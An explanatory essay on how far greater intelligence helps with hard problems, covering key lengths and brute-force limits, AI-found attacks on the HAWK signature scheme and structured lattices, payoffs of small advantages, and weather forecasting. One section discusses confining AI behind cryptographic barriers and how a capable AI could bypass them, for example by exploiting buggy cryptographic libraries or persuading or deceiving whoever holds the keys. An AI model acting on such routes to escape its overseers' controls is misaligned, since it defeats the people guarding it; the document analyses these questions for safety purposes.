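A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tests a trillion keys per second would take about 10^19 years to try them all. A machine a million times faster would still need about 11 trillion years, and the designer can cancel its advantage by adding 20 bits to the key, because 2^20 is about a million.

Longer keys add very little work for the user. Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES adds four rounds, or 40% more work, but it multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by 2^128. Designers can therefore choose a key far longer than any foreseeable attacker could search. A billion of the trillion-key machines, running for a century, would have about one chance in 100 million of finding a particular 128-bit key.

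The margin also has to allow for future attacks, because attackers can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* notes that intelligence agencies are widely believed to be storing messages already, in the hope of reading them with quantum computers. Switching to a longer key later does not protect messages already copied.

### Physical limits on trying every key

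Physics sets a minimum on the energy ordinary computation uses. According to a principle Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Erasing one bit for each of the 2^128 keys would take about 270 terawatt-hours, or nearly 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. Testing a key takes many more operations than that. At 10,000 erased bits per key, the search would use as much electricity as the world generates in almost 90 years, and real chips use far more than the minimum. Physics does not strictly rule out searching every 128-bit key, but the energy required makes it wildly impractical.

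Trying every 256-bit key, and erasing one bit per key, would take 3 × 10^54 joules even at 3 degrees above absolute zero, where erasing a bit takes a hundredth as much energy as at room temperature. The sun would need about 3 × 10^20 years to give off that much energy, and it has about 5 billion years left.

Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that erase information, and a computer could in principle avoid most of them. These estimates also assume that the attacker has to try the keys one by one.

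### What a better method is worth

Suppose an attack halves the effective length of a key, so that finding a k-bit key takes 2^(k/2) steps instead of 2^k. The table compares this attack with faster hardware. A trillionfold speedup is roughly the growth in computing power per dollar since the 1950s that Naam described.

| Attacker's gain | Work left for a 128-bit key | Work left for a 256-bit key | What cancels the gain |
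|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2^128 | 2^256 | |
| Machine a million times faster | 2^108 | 2^236 | 20 more bits |
| Machine a trillion times faster | 2^88 | 2^216 | 40 more bits |
| Method that halves the exponent | 2^64 | 2^128 | A key twice as long |

Against a 128-bit key, the method helps as much as a machine 18 billion billion times faster. It would cut the trillion-key machine's search from 10^19 years to seven months. Halving the exponent lowers the base from 2 to about 1.41 and doubles the length of key an attacker can search, just as perfect move ordering doubles the depth of a chess search.

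One such method already exists for quantum computers. Grover's algorithm, from 1996, finds a k-bit key in about 2^(k/2) steps, and theorists have proved that no quantum method that only tests candidates can do much better. The steps must run in sequence, so at a billion steps per second, finding a 128-bit key would take almost 600 years. Splitting the search among 100 machines would make it only ten times faster, and a 256-bit key would still take far too long to find.

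### Security without proof

The *one-time pad* is a cipher that provably has no shortcut. Its key is random, is as long as the message, and is never reused. An attacker who tries every key gets every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which is real, so unlimited intelligence would not help. But the sender first has to deliver a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send, which is rarely practical.

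Nobody has proved that any cipher with short keys is secure. A general proof would show that P and NP differ, because a fast method for NP-hard problems would also find keys. Adams acknowledges in his essay for Pebblebed that nobody has yet proved that they do. Even such a proof would not be enough, since a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key, not just in the worst case.

The evidence for security is therefore that many capable people have looked for a better method and failed. This evidence is stronger for some systems than for others, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains on his blog, A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering (2026). In a cipher such as AES, both sides share one key, and the designer is free to make the scrambling as messy as possible. *Public-key* systems, which let strangers set up a shared key or check each other's signatures, need a mathematical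 operation that anyone can do easily but only someone who holds a secret can easily undo. People have found only a handful of suitable operations, and Green thinks too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be certain no good attacks remain.

### HAWK

HAWK was a public-key system for digital signatures, which show that a message comes from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it. It was one of nine candidates in the third round of a NIST competition for signature schemes that could resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size, after the system had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science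 but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

The attack still takes exponential time, and it does not make full-sized HAWK keys practical to break. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that it reduces the number of elementary computing operations needed to find a key from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024. The exponent falls by less than half in both cases. The speedup is 4-trillionfold for HAWK-512, about as much as seven decades of progress in hardware, and about 10^32 for HAWK-1024. If the $100,000 had instead been spent on more computers to run the old attack, each doubling of their number would have halved the running time, which is equivalent to lowering the exponent by one.

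The HAWK team withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but HAWK's main attraction was efficiency. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says a secure version would not be efficient enough to compete. The designers had deliberately pushed efficiency to the limit and, in his words, "went one step too far".

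HAWK is strong evidence that a better method can help far more than better hardware, but weaker evidence that machines can find methods that people can't. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already worked out that one further discovery would halve the scheme's security bits. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks came very close, and a person reached similar results later in the week of the announcement. People have also broken a candidate more thoroughly without AI. In 2022, an attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a scheme that had passed NIST's initial tests.

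### Ciphers that have held

The same model made much less progress on AES. Cryptographers usually test a cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds, and the best attacks of the relevant kind reach 7 of the 10 rounds of AES with a 128-bit key. The model took about a week, a billion tokens of output and another $100,000 or so to make a 7-round attack 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of 8 to 10 bits. The improved attack still takes about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. Nobody uses the 7-round version, and the full cipher is unaffected.

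Extra rounds give designers a second safety margin besides key length. Anthropic also reports an attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack needed about 2^86 steps. The full cipher has 24 rounds, which leaves a margin of 11. For three other widely studied designs, Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1, the model improved attacks by less than a factor of ten.

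An older attack on AES shows how a long key protects a cipher even when someone finds a shortcut. Schneier on Security's *New Attack on AES* (2009) quotes the abstract of a paper describing an attack that recovers the key of full AES-256 in about 2^119 steps, which cuts the exponent by more than half. The attack works only if the attacker can see messages encrypted under several keys that are related in a known way, and a well-designed system does not allow this. Even against a system that does, 2^119 steps are too many to carry out.

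AES has withstood 25 years of public attacks, as well as extensive secret testing by the US National Security Agency (NSA). So far, AES fits the premise that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the rest. But most ciphers have had far less scrutiny, and even for AES, failed attacks do not show what a much more capable attacker would find.

### When longer keys add less security

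Adding bits is an effective defence only if the computation needed for the best attack grows exponentially. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its models, for some problems on *structured lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic structure. Two NIST standards rely on problems of this type. One of them, ML-KEM, sets up keys for browsers such as Chrome and messaging apps such as Signal.

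The running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is one measure of the lattice's size. This is far slower than exponential growth. If an attack takes 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2^256. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same change multiplies the work by only 131,072, so the designer has to increase n much more to get the same safety margin.

The algorithm does not threaten current systems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more components, so the slower growth does not apply to them directly. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises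 users to change nothing for now, because a mistake made in a rush to replace keys would be a greater risk.

Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. But it is now less confident that structured lattices will stay secure in the long term, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). CIRG expects researchers to improve the algorithm soon. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes that depend on different mathematical problems, so that one discovery does not break them all.

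### Hard problems as barriers around AI

Adams would confine AI using hard problems, which he describes as material for "boxes that no intelligence can escape". He gives no specific design and does not claim to know exactly how to turn cryptography into AI safety.

Part of the idea is sound. The operators of a power station could set its controls to obey only commands with a valid digital signature. An AI without the signing key would have to forge one, and if the scheme had no weakness, its intelligence would hardly improve its chances. The operators would need a cryptographic problem, preferably an old and heavily studied one with a large security margin. NP-hardness alone would not be enough, because solvers handle many large instances of NP-hard problems. HAWK would have been a bad choice, and even with a better one, the operators would be betting that the AI could not find a method that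 people had missed.

The more serious objection is that attackers usually bypass a cipher instead of breaking it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods the NSA used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency intercepted computers in the post and planted devices in them, tapped private cables between data centres, obtained keys through legal orders and break-ins, and exploited software errors that were not yet public. Branwen concludes that the exact difficulty of the mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security.

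Intelligence helps a lot with some of these methods. Before it attacked HAWK, Claude Mythos Preview had found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. A long key does not protect against such errors. For example, if a faulty program makes 128-bit keys in which only 32 bits are unpredictable, the trillion-key machine can find one in less than five milliseconds. An AI could also persuade or deceive someone who holds the key, and complexity theory does not measure how hard that is.

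Getting around a cipher still takes effort and carries risk. The NSA would have had less reason to intercept parcels and break into buildings if it could easily have broken the ciphers themselves. Many of these methods require someone to be physically present, and they work on only one target at a time and can be discovered. Good cryptography alone therefore does not confine a capable machine, but it gives the people guarding the machine fewer routes to watch. One of those routes is faulty software, which a capable AI can make much easier to attack, though defenders can use a similar AI to find and fix the errors first.

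## What a larger solvable problem is worth

An attacker who can search keys eight bits longer than anyone else can gains nothing if every key in use is far longer still. But if some keys have lengths in that extra eight-bit range, the attacker can read messages that nobody else can. The value of a lead therefore depends on more than its size. Even if a superhuman solver could handle only slightly larger problems than people can, the benefit would be small only if those problems brought just slightly greater rewards and the extra rewards made little difference in the long run.

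### Three shapes of payoff

Suppose people can solve problems up to size 100 and a machine can solve them up to size 120. If each added unit of size doubles the work, the machine needs about a million times as much computing power.

In the simplest case, the payoff is proportional to the size of the problem. If an engineering firm earns $1,000 for each component in a design, it earns $100,000 from a 100-component design by people and $120,000 from a 120-component design by the machine. A million times the computing power therefore raises the firm's income by 20%.

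Other tasks have a threshold. Suppose an airline needs a schedule for 110 flights, and one that leaves any out is useless. Only the machine earns the fee, and a machine that could schedule 140 flights would earn no more. The gain is large only because the airline's requirement lies between the 100 flights people can schedule and the 120 the machine can. If a thousand airlines had requirements spread evenly from 1 to 200 flights, people could serve 500 of them and the machine 600, which is again a 20% gain.

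In a contest, the payoff depends on what rivals can do. Suppose two firms compete for a $1 million contract, and the client chooses the better plan. If the firm with the larger solvable size always has the better plan, the firm with the machine always wins. If luck also plays a part, each firm's chance of winning might be proportional to its solvable size raised to some power, where a higher power means luck matters less. The firm with the machine then wins 55% of the time if the power is 1 and 86% if it is 10. The winner's gain comes mostly from the loser, so the total benefit may be small even when the winner's is large. If the losing firm buys the same machine, the two firms have equal chances again.

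### Small advantages that add up

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen argues that small advantages often bring large rewards. A chess program rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak would have an expected score of 94% per game. Without draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The table shows how repetition magnifies much smaller advantages, provided the games are independent.

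| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Thin profit margins have a similar effect. If a shipping company spends $97 for every $100 it earns, cutting costs by 1% raises its profit by about a third. But the best heuristics already find tours within 0.05% of the shortest on some very large maps, so a company that uses them has little to gain from shorter routes alone.

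Advantages can also compound. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% ends up with about 60% more money after 50 years. How often the gains can be reinvested matters a great deal. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that an investment that grows by 0.1% an hour is far better than one that grows 100-fold in a year. If the gains are reinvested every hour, the first grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. This assumes that the rate of return stays the same, which the other side disputes.

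Scott Aaronson's remark that machines need only have better heuristics than people is also about a contest, but it doesn't specify how much better. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* suggests that a slightly superhuman AI might be able to rearrange most of the matter in the visible universe. A commenter replied that groups of clever people are already slightly superhuman and cannot do this. The post gives no evidence that the threshold for doing so lies just above human ability.

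### Many copies at once

Training a Go champion takes at least 15 years and a search through millions of children for talent, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy a Go program. If a million copies searched together for the right setting of one box, they could handle only about 20 more switches than a single copy, because each switch doubles the number of settings. But if they worked on separate problems, they could solve a million times as many as a single copy, so the limit on problem size does not limit their total output.

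William Hertling's rebuttal of Naam relies on this. Hertling agreed that an AI would not improve itself beyond human understanding within moments. If it had 1,000 ideas for improvements and each took 12 hours to train and test, one round would take 1.4 years. The AI could not practically run the tests in parallel if it already needed 10,000 computers.

He disagreed with Naam about the following decades. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the same AI would need about 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Society would then contain a population of such minds, even if none was more intelligent than the first. This depends on hardware continuing to improve at that rate, and on there being enough separate problems worth solving.

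People combine their efforts less easily. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played an online chess game against Garry Kasparov, voting on each move, and lost after 62 moves. Yudkowsky suggests that AIs would do better because they could copy the best player's skill to all the others. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence.

### Saturation and bottlenecks

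The benefit of solving larger problems often levels off. For example, if a house is already bright enough, its owner will use more efficient light bulbs to save money, not to add light.

Another input may also run short first. In Yudkowsky's example, every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second takes two, and so on. Nine meals take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns, or 54 in all. If a machine takes over the buns, 54 units of work still produce only nine meals, because ten hot dogs take 55. In research, experiments, data or materials may limit progress as the hot dogs do here.

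The philosopher David Thorstad develops this case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep up the growth in transistors per chip rose 18-fold. He argues that more capable researchers would not escape this trend, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

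Thorstad adds that one slow step can limit how fast a whole process runs. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the process becomes only ten times faster. Energy, factories and the laws of physics impose further limits.

He also cites the study by Thompson and colleagues as evidence that exponential growth in computing power brings at best linear gains in performance, and challenges his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially. On the study's fitted line, the odds of beating a fixed chess opponent grow exponentially if computing power does. Part of the dispute therefore depends on the scale used to measure performance rather than on the data.

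Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore much stronger against explosive growth than against the value of a modest lead.

### What brain size suggests about payoffs

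On the pessimistic view, which Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w). A million units of work bring a gain of about 13.8, using natural logarithms. Adding those 13.8 units to the next round's work raises that round's gain by only about 0.00001, so reinvestment is almost useless.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against this is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', so the difference in ability did not require an exponentially larger brain. He separates two returns, the extra thinking that a larger brain provides and the extra descendants that better thinking brings. The first corresponds to the size of problem that can be solved, and the second to the payoff from solving it.

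The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour using less energy and shrinking the brain. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew as they became more efficient. Yudkowsky concludes that larger brains still improved thinking, and that better thinking still led to more descendants.

The evidence is less clear for recent evolution. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, so one or both returns may have levelled off. Much of the human lead over chimpanzees may also come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate across generations. If so, people have already crossed that threshold, and an AI could not gain as much by crossing it again. Yudkowsky grants that such thresholds exist but doubts that they all lie in the past. Natural selection also favours doing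 better than rivals, so the growth of brains is better evidence that intelligence helps in competition than that it brings a large total benefit.

Yudkowsky also accepts that bottlenecks matter, since faster thinking would not help astronomers much if they still had to wait for telescope time. But he notes that most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, which suggests that people, not instruments, are usually the limit.

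He also expected that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) would follow very soon. AlphaFold 2 has largely solved that problem, though not by pure thought, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This is only weak evidence against him, because AlphaFold is a specialised program that cannot plan or build anything, but it shows that solving one hard problem may leave other obstacles in place.

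### The value of finding oil

Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in BP's computing power went with a rise of 43 percentage points in the success rate of its exploratory offshore wells. BP uses the computers to turn echoes from underground into a picture of the rock. An average offshore well costs about $650 million, so each success costs about $2.2 billion if 30% of wells succeed and about $890 million if 73% do. A 43-point rise can therefore save more than a billion dollars per successful well.

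The same step cannot happen again, because only 27 points remain after it. Drilling also gets harder as companies use up the easy sites. With computing power held constant, BP's success rate fell by about 14 points a year. Its computing power grew roughly 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which on the fitted line is worth about 11 points a year, not quite enough to offset that decline. This is a real example of Thorstad's fishing pond. The extra computing power was still valuable, because success would have fallen much faster without it.

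The estimate is rough because it covers only one company. It leaves out three others because their data were too sparse or looked unreliable.

### Why weather forecasts have a horizon

Weather forecasts are worth about $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, according to an estimate that Thompson and colleagues cite. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error in three-day temperature forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by a third of a degree, so removing another full degree would take a thousand times as much computing power.

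Detail accounts for part of the computation in a weather forecast. A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each affects its neighbours. Halving the boxes' length, width and height multiplies their number by eight. Meteorologists would like boxes one kilometre wide, with more layers and variables, but this would take about 2,000 times as much computing power.

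More computing power cannot remove a second limit, which is that nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. Small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they double every d days, a starting error e reaches the largest tolerable error E after

d × log₂(E/e)

days. Suppose errors double every two days, the starting error is 0.1 degrees and the largest tolerable error is 3.2 degrees. The forecast is then useful for ten days. Each extra day takes about 1.4 times the precision, and a 20-day forecast takes 32 times the precision.

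This is the same logarithm as in the formula for solvable size, but the scarce resource is different. A better search method may find the right answer sooner because the answer is already among the candidates, whereas the information a forecast needs may be missing from the measurements. A forecaster with perfect equations and unlimited computing power would still need better instruments.

Greater precision probably extends forecasts of the real atmosphere by less than the formula predicts, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Each halving of the error may therefore add less time than the last. If one halving adds two days, the next adds one, the next half a day, and so on, all the halvings together can't add more than four days. Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for a detailed forecast at about two weeks.

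*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges that figure. The researchers used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind trained on past weather. They ran it on past dates, compared its forecasts with what had happened, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The best starting conditions they found produced skilful forecasts for at least 33 days.

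This method can't predict the future because it requires knowing the outcome. It also may not show how predictable the real atmosphere is. The adjusted starting conditions helped less in a second model, which suggests that they partly corrected GraphCast's own errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) notes that many learned models fail to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. Such a model could make the weather look more predictable than it is.

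### What learned weather models changed

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a learned model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports that the new model uses about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast and is up to 20% better on some measures. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026) reports that NOAA's learned model produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, with 0.3% of the computing power its physics-based model uses. Small teams can now build such models too. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) trained and tested its model on one server with three graphics processors.

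The gain in forecast range is much smaller than the gain in computing cost. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports up to an extra day of warning. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model had predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than the official US forecasters so far that year. The evidence is still limited for forecasts several weeks ahead. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) says its test period of two and a half years is too short for firm conclusions.

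An extra day of reliable forecasting can still be worth a great deal. If a city needs three days to evacuate and forecasters can reliably predict a hurricane's path only two and a half days ahead, one more day makes a full evacuation possible. A city that needs only two days gains much less, and one that needs five may gain almost nothing.

The value also depends on which errors remain. A University at Albany team tested Google's model on 385 tropical cyclones and found that it beat NOAA's hurricane model in forecasts one to five days ahead but tended to underestimate how strong storms would become, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). Lee describes a study in which ECMWF's physics-based model consistently did better than three learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, when a good forecast matters most.

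Learned models have not replaced the physics. They were trained on decades of weather records, and the energy figures cover making a forecast but not training the model. ECMWF says its learned system for producing many forecasts at once still gets its starting conditions from a physics-based method. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, November 2026) describes an experimental system that works directly from observations instead. This system could make better use of existing measurements, but it cannot recover conditions that no instrument recorded.

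### Predicting the benefit for a particular task

*Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that setting limits on what an AI could achieve requires analysis linking computing resources to performance on many tasks, and then to economic, military or social outcomes. For any one task, the first step is to find out how the size of the largest solvable problem changes with ability. Researchers can measure part of this by giving existing solvers more time and by comparing old methods with new ones, but they cannot test a method that nobody has invented.

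They also need to know how the payoff changes between the largest problem people can solve and the largest the machine can solve. An average over all sizes can mislead, because an airline with 110 flights and one with 130 would put opposite values on the same machine. If data, instruments or materials run out first, the relevant size is the largest those resources allow.

The value of solving a larger problem can also depend on competition. A shorter delivery route saves the same fuel whether or not a rival has one, but a trading program that predicts prices slightly better than its rivals may lose most of its profit once their predictions are as good. In a contest, the value of a lead depends on how long it lasts, how often the contest repeats and whether the winner can use the prize to extend the lead.
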